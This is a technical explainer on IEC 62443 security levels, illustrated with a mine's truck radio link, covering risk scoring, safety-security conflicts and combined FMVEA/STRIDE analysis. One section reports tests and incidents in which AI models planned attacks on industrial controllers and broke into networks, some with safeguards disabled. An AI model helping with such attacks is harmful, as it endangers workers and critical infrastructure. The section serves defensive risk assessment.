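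| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial control | High |

Requiring the same security level for everything would often demand too much. For instance, encrypting all the data in a safety system can complicate testing and maintenance. The analyst may therefore set a separate level for each of the seven foundational requirements and write them as a vector of seven numbers. Excluding SL 0, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, and many pairs of them cannot be ranked. For example, a zone with level 3 for authentication and level 1 for availability is neither more nor less secure overall than a zone with those levels reversed.

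IEC 62443 defines three types of security level. The target level (SL-T) comes from the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the highest level a product can reach when configured correctly, and the achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installed system actually provides.

Part 3-3 (IEC, 2013) lists the features a whole system needs for each capability level, and part 4-2 (2019) does the same for components. One requirement in part 4-2 is about devices identifying themselves to other devices. A component does not need this ability at level 1. At level 2 it must be able to prove its identity, and at level 3 that identity must be unique to the component. Level 4 adds nothing more.

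Part 4-1, on the supplier's development process, has eight practices:

1. managing security within the company
2. specifying security requirements, including a model of the threats
3. designing for security
4. implementing the design securely
5. testing
6. handling reported vulnerabilities
7. supplying updates
8. writing security instructions for users

Several of these continue after the sale. The 2018 edition is still in force. IEC has a second edition in draft, and its comment period closed in December 2025.

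### A target level for the truck's radio link

Take the scanner at the blind junction that tells a truck by radio to stop. The scanner and the truck's stopping controls are in two safety-related zones, and the radio link is the conduit between them. The mine is most worried about a dismissed contractor who knows the equipment, owns a suitable radio and holds a grudge. That person has skills specific to industrial control and moderate resources, which points to SL 3. An illustrative target might look like this:

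| Foundational requirement | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | The contractor could imitate the scanner |
| Use control | 3 | The contractor knows how to change the link's settings |
| System integrity | 3 | A forged "tunnel clear" message could kill somebody |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | An eavesdropper learns little from the messages |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | The contractor might enter through the office network |
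| Timely response to events | 2 | Staff should notice an intrusion, but the link must protect people before they do |
| Resource availability | 2 | A blocked link stops the truck, which mainly costs production |

The vector is (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2). Suppose the best available radio matches it except that the first value, for authentication, is 2 because all the radios in the mine share one key. An attacker who stole one radio could then imitate any of them. Part 3-3 allows compensating countermeasures, so the integrator could give each scanner its own key and add an authentication code to its messages. If a technician then leaves the factory key in place, the achieved level for authentication falls below 3 even though the equipment is capable of level 3.

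Another analyst could defend different numbers. A blocked link gets a 2 here only because a stopped truck seemed safe, but a stopped truck is not always safe when trucks travel close together.

### Harm to people and tolerable risk

Safety analysts rate the severity of an injury. The first risk assessment under part 3-2 also considers damage to the environment, production, product quality, finances, legal compliance and reputation. The standard does not prevent a mine from giving a death and a month without production the same top score, and a manager with a limited budget might then protect the ore-processing plant before the junction.

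Security standards do pay some attention to people's safety, though. ISASecure, a certification scheme for the series, lists safety first among the things the standards aim to improve. For hazardous processes, part 3-2 also directs the analyst to the results of the safety analysis, which should show realistically how an attack could harm people.

The freedom to choose a tolerable risk matters more. Organisations often use a risk matrix, which combines likelihood with impact. According to Kivelä and colleagues, part 3-2 mentions these matrices only in an informative annex and lets each organisation decide how its matrix translates into a target level. Two mines with identical trucks could set targets of 2 and 3 for the same radio link, and both would comply.

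Safety standards also leave some of this freedom, because the scoring method in IEC 62061 is only informative. But many machine types have their own safety standard, which can state how rigorously the manufacturer must build a given safety function. Competing manufacturers then work to the same requirement. The general parts of IEC 62443, however, set no target level for any type of machine.

### Braband's criticism of the draft formula

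A draft of part 3-2 that circulated in August 2015 offered a way to calculate the target level. Braband, who worked in the rail division of Siemens, thought it was dangerous. The analyst scored likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get the risk:

R = L × I

The draft set the tolerable risk at 4. Dividing R by 4 gave a "cyber security risk reduction factor", and the target level followed from

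SL-T = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For the scores that the matrix can produce, the result is:

| Risk score | Target level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 3 |
| 20 to 25 | 4 |

Suppose a forged message at the junction could cause a death (impact 5) and is rated "unlikely" (likelihood 2). The risk is 10, so the target is SL 2. If the analyst changes the likelihood to "remote" (1), the risk falls to 5 and the target falls to SL 1. A trivial loss that is certain to happen also scores 5 and gets the same protection.

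Braband's main objection was that these scores are ordinal. They put the categories in order but do not measure the distances between them, so multiplying or dividing them has no defined meaning. In the mine, an unlikely death scores 5 × 2 = 10 and ranks below a likely moderate loss, which scores 3 × 4 = 12. If the analyst instead numbers the five impacts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, keeping them in the same order, the death scores 16 × 2 = 32 and the moderate loss only 4 × 4 = 16. This arbitrary choice of numbers reverses the ranking. In a typical example of such scoring, Braband found that two scenarios with equal scores could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

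Braband also objected that the draft gave no reason for setting the tolerable risk at 4, and that its formula produced one number where the rest of the series uses seven. In his view, the draft treated the security level as an amount of risk reduction, although the other parts define it by the type of attacker. It also did not explain why a risk score of 20 should call for protection against an attacker with extensive resources. A target of 0 made no sense to him for a safety-related system, which always needs protection against accidental violations. The draft presented the matrix and formula only as examples, but he thought its description of the process made them a blueprint.

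He proposed keeping the matrix but dropping the arithmetic. For the radio link, the analyst would start with level 1 for all seven requirements and place each attack scenario in the matrix. If the forged message was still an unacceptable risk, the analyst would raise authentication and integrity to level 2 and reassess every scenario, since a change can have side effects elsewhere. The analyst would repeat this until all the risks were acceptable. An analyst could also start from the expected attacker, as in the vector above, and use the matrix as a check.

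The published 2020 edition removed the false precision. It prescribes no formula. An organisation may derive the target from the gap between estimated and tolerable risk, or from the descriptions of attackers, and may express it as one number or as a vector. But the standard still does not explain how an amount of risk relates to a type of attacker, and an organisation that multiplies ordinal scores in its own matrix can still comply.

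The same criticism applies less strongly to IEC 62061, which adds ordinal scores for exposure, probability and avoidance. Addition is easier to defend because each step on the exposure scale stands for a several-fold change in frequency, so adding steps is roughly like multiplying probabilities. The designer of a safety function must also test the design against a failure rate, and there is no equivalent test for the security of the radio link.

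### Why SL 3 does not correspond to SIL 3

The similar names invite a false comparison. Braband suggests that IEC 62443 may have four levels of protection because most safety standards have four, but the two scales measure different things:

| | SIL 3 | SL 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate | Protection suits a stated type of attacker |
| Applies to | One safety function | A zone, conduit or component, often with a separate level for each foundational requirement |
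| Difference from level 2 | Ten times fewer dangerous failures allowed | A more skilled and better-equipped attacker |
| Combining several parts | The designer adds their PFH values | No rule for adding levels |

A safety function can need a high safety integrity level (SIL) but only a low security level (SL), or the reverse. An emergency stop in the truck's cab might need SIL 3, but SL 1 could be enough if it is wired directly into the power circuit and has no network connection. A warning lamp at the junction might need only SIL 1, but SL 3 could be reasonable if its supplier maintains it over the internet, because an attacker could use the lamp's controller to reach other equipment.

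In safety standards, the closest counterpart to a security level is the set of precautions against systematic faults. Those precautions become stricter as the SIL rises, but part 4-1 requires the same development practices whether a radio is meant to reach SL 1 or SL 3. Its four-step maturity scale grades only how consistently the supplier follows them. A product that must resist a skilled attacker therefore needs more security features, but part 4-1 does not require its developers to check those features more thoroughly for mistakes.

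### What assessors check

A developer of a safety system collects evidence at each stage, from requirements to final tests. According to Kivelä and colleagues, the developer combines this evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and presents it to an assessor to get a certificate. Under IEC 61508-1, how independent the assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but SIL 3 requires an assessor from a separate department, or from a separate organisation if the design is unusually new or complex.

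Unlike functional-safety standards, IEC 62443 does not tie the independence of testers to the level claimed. Part 4-1 requires only some separation between testers and developers. A supplier can hire an outside laboratory, and many customers insist on it, but the standard also allows a supplier to declare on its own that a radio reaches SL 3.

For years the series also lacked a common method for evaluating components, so two laboratories could test the same radio against part 4-2 in different ways and reach different results. IEC (2025) addressed this with a Technical Specification, TS 62443-6-2, intended to make evaluations repeatable. The evidence it calls for resembles part of a safety case. According to IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, manufacturers should prepare threat models, design documents, test reports and a description of the product's operating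 environment.

The specification does not set up a certification scheme or name tools for penetration testing, in which testers attack a product to find its vulnerabilities. It treats the part 4-1 development process as a prerequisite but does not cover how to evaluate it. An evaluation of the radio could therefore be repeatable and still depend on somebody else's judgement of how carefully the supplier wrote the software.

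### Why a failure rate may be the wrong measure

Security engineers can reply that a counterpart to PFH would mislead people because attackers, unlike faulty brake valves, adapt when a designer improves the product. If the mine adds authentication codes to the radio link, the contractor may switch from the radio to the laptop that technicians use to program the truck. Successful attacks on the radio would fall to zero without making anybody at the junction safer. An analyst who has to describe the attacker must think about all the routes that person might use.

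The reply justifies leaving out a failure rate, but not the looser demands on evidence and independence. A standard could require a longer test attack by a more experienced outside team for SL 3 than for SL 2 without giving its probability of success.

On one point the security standard protects safety directly. In part 3-3, IEC (2013) included a clause on the support of essential functions, meaning functions needed to maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. Security measures must not harm these functions unless a risk assessment supports the measure. The clause has several specific consequences for a safety function such as the truck's emergency stop:

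- Checking somebody's identity must not prevent the stop from starting.
- The system must not lock an account that an essential function needs, even temporarily.
- Essential functions must continue if a firewall at the edge of the zone closes all connections.
- A flood of network traffic must not prevent the safety function from acting.

The exception for risk assessments weakens the rule, because the organisation that wants the security measure may also write the assessment. The term "essential function" is also misunderstood. In *Terminology in IEC 62443*, Huehn draws on experience with safety-related products and writes that colleagues keep confusing an essential function with whatever the customer buys the product to do. A radio supplier who makes that mistake might protect the data rate and overlook the stop signal. Huehn is also unsure whether most components have essential functions.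 The maker of a general-purpose radio may not know that a mine will use it to stop trucks, so in practice the integrator has to apply the rule.

### AI agents and the attacker's skill

The definitions of SL 2, 3 and 4 assume that an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation rise together. AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, weaken that assumption. An attacker with generic skills and little money may now be able to get specialist help with industrial equipment from an agent.

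Tests in 2026 support this concern. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported on experiments by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a report showing that Anthropic's Claude could help plan attacks on controllers used by water utilities.

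Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Each model received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the best American one in 5.2 percent. The models only planned the attacks, so the figures do not show how often an attack would work on real equipment. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. It also gave them only simple supporting software, and better tools might have raised their scores.

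Models have also become better at breaking into well-defended networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network AISI had built. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, using routes the testers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use them this way.

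Attacks outside the laboratory have been less sophisticated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. They mainly changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. In IEC 62443's terms, the NCSC's evidence suggests that attackers' resources have changed more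 than their skills.

A case Johnson describes suggests that the skills attackers need are changing as well. An attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a system passed commands to its database. The flaw was of a familiar type, but the attacker did not need to know how to find it.

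On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that attackers have used an automated tool called ARTEX since at least August against targets including energy and manufacturing companies. The FBI's advice focused on online applications, cloud services and systems open to customers or suppliers. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC described an attack in which an AI agent made a machine dangerous to people.

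Attackers' motivation has probably changed least. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. But an attack that takes 90 minutes of a computer's time needs less motivation than one that takes a person several weeks.

If the mine had chosen SL 2 for its radio link because its likely attackers knew nothing about industrial control, it would now have to plan for attackers with few resources, little motivation and specialist skills on demand. None of the levels describes that combination. SL 3 would be the cautious choice, but even that is less reassuring than it used to be. A radio that met the SL 3 requirements when IEC published part 3-3 in 2013 has the same features today, while many more people may be able to mount the kind of attack it was meant to resist.

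The NCSC's finding about good practice suggests that the mine should first meet the level it has already chosen, for example by cancelling old passwords and installing updates. Raising the target will not help if the installed system does not meet the existing one. The mine may also need to reconsider the level 2 it set for resource availability. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt them. An agent that tries thousands of bad commands could stop the trucks without getting past the authentication.

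## What happens when safety and security requirements conflict?

Engineers can usually find a design that meets both requirements, but it needs extra hardware, slows maintenance or reduces production. Standards for nuclear plants and road vehicles require safety and security teams to coordinate. Machine makers mostly have advice rather than requirements, and one IEC specification that set firmer rules lapsed at the start of 2025.

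*Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC PAS 63325, 2020) defines a conflict as a lack of coordination between safety measures and security countermeasures that keeps a safety measure from reaching its required performance. This definition covers only conflicts that impair safety. It includes encryption that delays a truck's stop signal, but not a maintenance port that technicians leave open so they can reset the brakes quickly, even though the open port helps an attacker.

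### How the two life cycles differ

A safety team validates the truck's stopping function before release and normally returns to it only after a modification, while a security team also has to react to events that may have nothing to do with the truck itself:

| Event | Safety work | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| The mine fits a new brake controller | Analyse the change and validate again | Assess the controller and its connections |
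| A researcher publishes a vulnerability in the radio | Usually none | Reassess at once |
| A technician leaves with a grudge | None | Cancel passwords and check recent changes |
| A year passes with no changes | Routine tests | Scheduled review |

In *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (2019), the British security consultant StJohn-Green says that a fixed schedule is not enough for security work. The mine also needs people who can recognise when an assessment no longer holds.

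Safety engineers achieve much of their rigour by fixing the conditions in which a system will operate. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) contrasts this with security, where the argument that a system is protected has to remain valid through faster change. Freezing a truck's software therefore preserves the evidence that the truck is safe, but its security gets worse.

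### Patching safety software

Suppose a researcher finds that an overlong message can overwrite part of the memory in the truck's brake controller. The supplier writes a patch in two weeks, but analysing the change, repeating the tests and renewing the certificate take four months. If researchers made three such discoveries a year, evenly spaced, the trucks would always have a known vulnerability.

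PAS 63325 required analysis, and tests where necessary, to confirm that no security change, including a patch, harmed the safety function. If the mine could not install a patch at once, it was supposed to track the vulnerability and look for compensating measures that left safety intact. A security manager had to approve these measures.

In the mine, a compensating measure might be a gateway that discards overlong messages, or a ban on remote maintenance until the patch is ready. The ban means sending technicians underground. The gateway also needs maintenance, and a badly written filter could discard a genuine stop message. A safety engineer should therefore approve the gateway too, although the specification did not explicitly require this.

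A better approach is to keep the software most likely to need patches outside the safety-related part of the controller. With a black channel, the supplier can update the radio and encryption software without recertifying the brakes, if it can show that the update cannot interfere with the safety layer. This requires a second processor or strong evidence of separation. A fix to the safety layer itself still has to go through the four-month process.

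Some owners would prefer to leave a certified system untouched and put all the security around it, which StJohn-Green calls seductive but unrealistic. No outer barrier is perfect, so the system also needs ways to detect an intruder and recover, and adding them means changing the certified system.

Disconnecting a safety system from the network can give engineers time to deal with a security problem. StJohn-Green reports that after the attack on the Triconex controllers in Saudi Arabia, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network. Engineers then lose continuous remote diagnostics. The truck at the blind junction cannot be disconnected while it is working, because its stop signal arrives by radio.

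### Logging in during an emergency

Suppose a fire starts in a tunnel where a parked truck is blocking the only exit. A supervisor in the control room tries to drive the truck away remotely, but the console has locked after several wrong passwords. The lock is meant to keep intruders from controlling the truck, but here it also stops the supervisor from clearing the exit.

Stopping a truck is the easier case. If an operator had to spend 30 seconds logging in, a truck travelling at 20 km/h would cover about 167 metres before the operator could stop it. Under the essential-functions rule in IEC 62443-3-3, the stop button should therefore work without a login, although anybody who reaches it can then halt production.

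A command to move a truck is a harder case because it could also crush someone. But the definition of an essential function, which IEC reprints in TR 63069, includes the operator's ability to see and control the equipment. A console that goes blank after ten minutes without a keystroke can therefore be a problem even if the emergency stop still works.

One solution is for the mine to keep the console logged in and admit only authorised staff to the control room. The annex to PAS 63325 included physical measures of this kind to compensate for weaker access control. However, the mine has to staff or guard the room, and its records may not show who gave a command. Restricting entry also doesn't protect against a malicious operator.

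Another solution is an emergency key in a sealed box. Using it could sound an alarm, record the event and allow the supervisor to drive one truck at walking pace. The low speed limits what a thief could do with the key, but it also slows an evacuation. The mine has to practise the procedure and replace the key after each use.

### Encryption and a 30-millisecond timeout

Suppose the truck sends a request to the scanner and stops if no valid reply arrives within 30 milliseconds. Without encryption, the exchange takes 14 milliseconds. Encrypting and decrypting both messages adds four operations:

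| Time for each operation | Total exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 18 ms | 12 ms to spare |
| 3 ms | 26 ms | 4 ms to spare |
| 5 ms | 34 ms | The truck stops on every exchange |

These figures are illustrative, but the problem is familiar. StJohn-Green warns that security measures common in office computing can add delays or processing loads that are unacceptable in a control system. A safety team may also object to encryption because it is one more function that can fail.

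The designer could leave out encryption and keep only the authentication code, which stops a forger. This saves some processing time but lets an eavesdropper read the traffic. A faster chip avoids that compromise, but trucks already in service would have to be refitted and validated again.

The designer could also lengthen the timeout. Raising it from 30 to 50 milliseconds lets a truck at 20 km/h travel another 11 centimetres before it brakes, so the scanner has to detect people slightly earlier. In a tunnel, that is a minor adjustment. On a press, where a hand might approach the blade at 2 metres per second, the same change requires moving the light barrier 4 centimetres farther away. The operator then has to reach farther on every cycle and may be tempted to bypass the barrier.

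Average delay is a poor guide to whether the design will work. If the truck makes 50 exchanges a second, one late reply in 100,000 would stop it about every 33 minutes. Engineers therefore have to measure the slowest exchanges, including those made while the devices are changing keys. Automated tools may not do this for them. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) describes software that recommends safety and security designs, but notes that the software's trade-off analysis did not yet cover the delay a security measure adds.

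### Shutting down after a suspected intrusion

A mine's ventilation fans protect people only while running. Suppose an alarm reports an unknown login on the fan controller while 40 people are underground. Shutting down the controller would end the intruder's access but also cut off the air supply. Leaving it on might let the intruder stop the fans later.

PAS 63325 told owners to decide on their response to a critical attack in advance, and listed three possibilities:

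- keep the system running unchanged for a short time
- isolate it until somebody has removed the threat
- shut down the process and bring it to a safe state

IEC gave the example of an operator's workstation that has a virus and may only need to be isolated temporarily, whereas a failed safety controller may require an immediate shutdown.

Isolating the mine's fans is the best first step. Staff disconnect the network and switch to a separate hard-wired circuit that runs the fans at a fixed speed. They bring everyone out before shutting down the controller and cleaning it. The separate circuit is needed because an intruder may already have changed the controller's program, and disconnecting the network would not undo that. The mine has to pay for the second circuit, and it loses remote control of the airflow during the incident.

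False alarms are a strong argument against automatic shutdown. If the detector raises one false alarm a week and a real intrusion happens once in ten years, the mine will have about 520 false alarms for every real intrusion. Stopping the trucks each time would be expensive, and stopping the fans would be dangerous.

A narrower response is to block the dangerous command and leave the rest of the system running. Amorim, Kann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation*, tried this on a model warehouse with nine storage bays. In their example, an attacker who has taken over the main controller orders the machinery to store an item when every bay is full, which would cause a collision. If a command falls outside a sequence that they have mathematically proved safe, their software blocks it and triggers a fail-safe. They describe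 the added delay as moderate and acceptable in many applications.

The method assumes that the fail-safe is always safe to carry out and that the attacker has not compromised the checking software. The first assumption suits a warehouse. But Amorim and colleagues themselves point out that a blast furnace can be damaged unless operators shut it down in a particular order. Its fail-safe would have to be a shutdown procedure, and enough equipment would have to keep working to complete it.

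### What IEC TR 63069 advises

Each of these answers needs someone who can weigh safety against security. In many companies the two teams have no common manager below the board, and StJohn-Green thinks the board is far too late a stage to settle design details. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) adds that the teams often work in different locations.

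IEC TR 63069 tries to divide the work between security specialists and safety engineers. The security specialists establish a "security environment", which IEC defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". The safety engineers then evaluate the safety functions on the assumption that those countermeasures work. This assumption is part of the report's first guiding principle, which also recommends that countermeasures protect safety functions from the effects of threats.

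The division is attractive because few safety engineers could assess an encryption scheme, but the safety engineer Peter Ladkin attacked it in posts to a specialist mailing list. His *"Protected" Environments* (2018) gives the example of a computer in one building that controls a turbine in another through a cable with a signal repeater. Engineers who assume a secure environment will add a checksum to catch accidental errors but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to the repeater can then alter the messages.

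The missing step is a check that the countermeasures are complete. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, prefers the approach of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which describes a security environment by listing the threats and attackers it covers. A safety engineer can then see that protection against anything else is uncertain. On the same mailing list, the software engineer Martyn Thomas made the related complaint that the definition describes something everybody wants but does not help anybody build it or prove they have it (Thomas, 2019, in *IEC TR 63069*).

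These criticisms are persuasive for the mine. If the truck's safety engineer assumes that the radio link is secure, the encryption delay might not be added to the timing calculation until the two designs are combined. The assumption would be more useful as a written condition, such as "only these two devices hold the key", with a named person responsible for checking it and telling the safety team if it stops being true.

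Ladkin also agreed with a suggestion that the report ignored the harm countermeasures can do to safety. That criticism is too strong for the published report, which has a clause on trade-off analysis. The clause places the safety and security assessments within a higher-level risk assessment, where engineers can compare their results. But the IEC report's contents list shows that the clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for guidance on settling a dispute over a timeout.

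Trade-off analysis can also save money. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) notes that a safety measure and a security measure sometimes support each other so well that one becomes unnecessary. For example, a locked gate that keeps people away from moving trucks may also keep intruders away from the trucks' maintenance ports.

Different vocabularies make the comparison harder. TR 63069 lists 12 terms with multiple definitions in IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) counts about 60 such terms, roughly half of them with moderate to significant differences in meaning.

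### The lapsed specification and the planned one

PAS 63325 went further than TR 63069 by including requirements. Safety and security staff had to communicate throughout the life cycle, with clear responsibilities and special procedures for work that involved both. When safety and security measures conflicted, staff had to find a compromise that still achieved the tolerable risk, and neither side had automatic priority.

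The document's weakness was that it was only a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs approval from just a simple majority of the committee and can last at most four years. IEC published it in December 2020, and IEC's catalogue lists it as withdrawn on 2 January 2025. A company can still follow its procedures but can no longer cite it as a current IEC document.

The planned replacement for TR 63069 is a Technical Specification with the same number. DIN, the German standards body, began its project for the document on 25 April 2025, according to its *Framework for safety and security*. The specification's scope is "requirements and recommendations" for applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, whereas the existing report gives only guidance. DIN still lists the specification as a project and gives no publication date.

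The 2019 report remains current. IEC still sells it and gives its stability date as 2026, when the committee decides whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. The European version had its own review in January and February 2026, and the record shows a decision to confirm it.

### Duties in other industries

Several industries have turned at least part of this coordination into a requirement:

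| Document | Industry | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511-1:2016 | Process plants | A security risk assessment of the safety system | The method and when to repeat it |
| IEC 62859:2016 | Nuclear plants | Coordination of safety and security in the control systems | Detailed procedures |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Road vehicles | Communication between safety and security teams | How the teams settle a conflict |
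| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Road vehicles | Communication between security and related disciplines | How the disciplines settle a conflict |
| IEC TR 63069:2019 | Industrial control | Nothing, as it only advises | Whether to coordinate at all |

Process-industry sites such as chemical plants have to assess the security of their safety systems, but they could do so without checking whether the resulting countermeasures slow an emergency shutdown.

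IEC 62859 deals with conflicts most directly and gives examples of requirements that may clash. StJohn-Green worries that readers could take it to mean that security is considered only after the safety architecture is settled. By then, a designer may have chosen a controller too slow for encryption. He contrasts the standard with guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which calls for considering both sets of requirements together and repeatedly.

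In the car industry, both safety and security standards require safety and security teams to communicate, but ISO 26262 puts its guidance on how their work should interact in an informative, non-binding annex. Teams that meet regularly can still disagree about whether to delay a patch.

The third edition of IEC 61508-1 will not close the gap for other industries. A note in its draft scope refers readers to TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security (IEC). The draft falls between two proposals. Ladkin's would have required developers to address the vulnerabilities they identify and to show that they have met the resulting security requirements, while a rival proposal would have excluded security analysis altogether.

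## How can the two risk analyses be combined?

Engineers can add threats to the safety analysis, run a single analysis of both accidents and attacks, or keep separate analyses and have the two teams exchange results at fixed points. Adding threats is the easiest option for a machine maker, because it extends a worksheet that many safety teams already use. A single analysis is better at finding dangerous interactions between machines, while separate analyses suit companies with specialists in both safety and security. Whichever option they choose, engineers have no reliable way to estimate how likely an attack is.

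### Adding threats to a failure analysis

Hänninen and colleagues added threats to the safety analysis of the mine's vehicles. Kivelä and colleagues did the same for machines in general and specified the scoring in more detail. They started from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which an engineer lists the ways each component can fail and how each failure affects the machine. In an extended version called FMVEA, the engineer also lists what an attacker could do to the component.

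The engineer first draws a diagram of the devices, the stored data and the messages between them, and marks where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Six types of threat, known by their initials as STRIDE, then serve as prompts. Microsoft devised the list for ordinary software. Kivelä and colleagues matched each type to foundational requirements of IEC 62443:

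| Threat | Example at the blind junction | Foundational requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's radio poses as the scanner | Identification and authentication |
| Tampering | Somebody changes "stop" to "clear" | System integrity |
| Repudiation | A technician denies having changed a setting | Identification and authentication; use control |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads the messages | Data confidentiality |
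| Denial of service | A jammer blocks the link | Resource availability; restricted data flow |
| Elevation of privilege | A guest account gains control of the scanner | Use control; system integrity |

The engineer then gives each threat four scores from 1 to 3:

- the attacker's motivation, from a passing opportunist (1) to somebody whose main target is this machine (3)
- the attacker's capabilities, from low to high
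- how easily the attacker can reach the component, from no network (1) through a private network (2) to a public one (3)
- how common the technology is, from restricted (1) to standard (3)

The four scores add up to an attack score between 4 and 12. The engineer multiplies it by a severity from 1 to 4, which should be at least 3 if the threat affects safety:

Risk = attack score × severity

A risk below 15 gives a target of SL 1, 15 to 23 gives SL 2, and 24 or more gives SL 3. Kivelä and colleagues left out SL 4 because they considered it unreasonable to expect a machine to withstand a state-level attacker.

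They tried the method on a controller they were developing, which had one circuit card for safety functions and another for everything else. For false operating data, an insider scored 8 × 2 = 16 and an outside hacker 7 × 2 = 14, so the target was SL 2 for the insider and SL 1 for the hacker. Breaking into the communication software on the non-safety card could give access to the safety card. That threat had a severity of 4, and its target was SL 3 for either attacker.

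Braband's objection to multiplying ordinal scores applies here too. But the attack score has little influence when a threat could kill somebody (severity 4). A score of 4 or 5 then gives SL 2, and every higher score gives SL 3.

### A false "tunnel clear" message from start to finish

Suppose the truck receives a "tunnel clear" message while a surveyor is standing in the junction. The truck drives on and hits the surveyor, so the severity is 4. The engineer lists the possible causes, with illustrative scores in the order given above:

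| Cause | Type | Attack score | Risk | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the scanner hides the surveyor | Failure | – | – | SIL 3 |
| A dismissed contractor's radio poses as the scanner | Spoofing | 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 36 | SL 3 |
| The contractor replays an old "clear" message | Tampering | 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 36 | SL 3 |
| A technician plugs in a laptop and shrinks the detection area | Tampering | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 24 | SL 3 |
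| An intruder from the internet takes over the scanner's software | Elevation of privilege | 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 32 | SL 3 |

The failure is still assessed under IEC 62061, because the assessment requires a failure rate rather than an attack score. The engineer also scores jamming (9 × 2 = 18, SL 2) and eavesdropping (9 × 1 = 9, SL 1). Kivelä and colleagues take the worst result for each foundational requirement and base the level for timely response on the overall target. In the standard's order, this gives the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2).

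Describing the contractor earlier gave the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2) for the same radio link. The two vectors differ on restricted data flow and timely response. The earlier 3 for restricted data flow is more sensible, because the intruder from the internet needs a path into the scanner's network. The STRIDE mapping misses this because it links restricted data flow only to denial of service.

Next, the engineer chooses the measures. A self-test and a second sensor deal with the dirt. Each scanner gets its own key and adds an authentication code to its messages, and the truck numbers its requests to defeat replays. Changing the detection area requires a physical key at the scanner. A gateway blocks connections from the office network. Finally, the truck gets a short-range scanner of its own and slows down near the junction, which protects the surveyor even if the engineer has overlooked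 a way to send the false message.

Kivelä and colleagues list inherently safe design as a remedy for hazards but not for threats, because they found it hard to see how the idea could apply to security. It applies well in the mine, where a separate tunnel for pedestrians would remove the danger regardless of who sent the message.

The engineer then checks whether the measures have created new hazards or threats. Authentication adds delay, so the 30-millisecond timeout needs rechecking. The truck's new scanner has a maintenance port, which needs its own rows in the table. The risk score will not fall, because the authentication code changes neither the contractor's motivation nor the type of radio. The engineer therefore has to compare the level the finished link achieves with the target.

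The team should keep this evidence:

| Evidence | Who keeps it | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of the data flows, with the assumption that only the scanner and the truck hold the key | Integrator | A new device joins the network |
| Scores, reasons and the analysts' names | Integrator | A new vulnerability, an incident or the scheduled review |
| PFH calculation for the stopping function | Truck manufacturer | A part changes |
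| Tests with forged, replayed and late messages | Integrator | A software update |
| Approved software version and scanner settings | Mine | After each maintenance visit |
| Remaining risks, such as a technician with a valid key | Mine | Somebody with access leaves |

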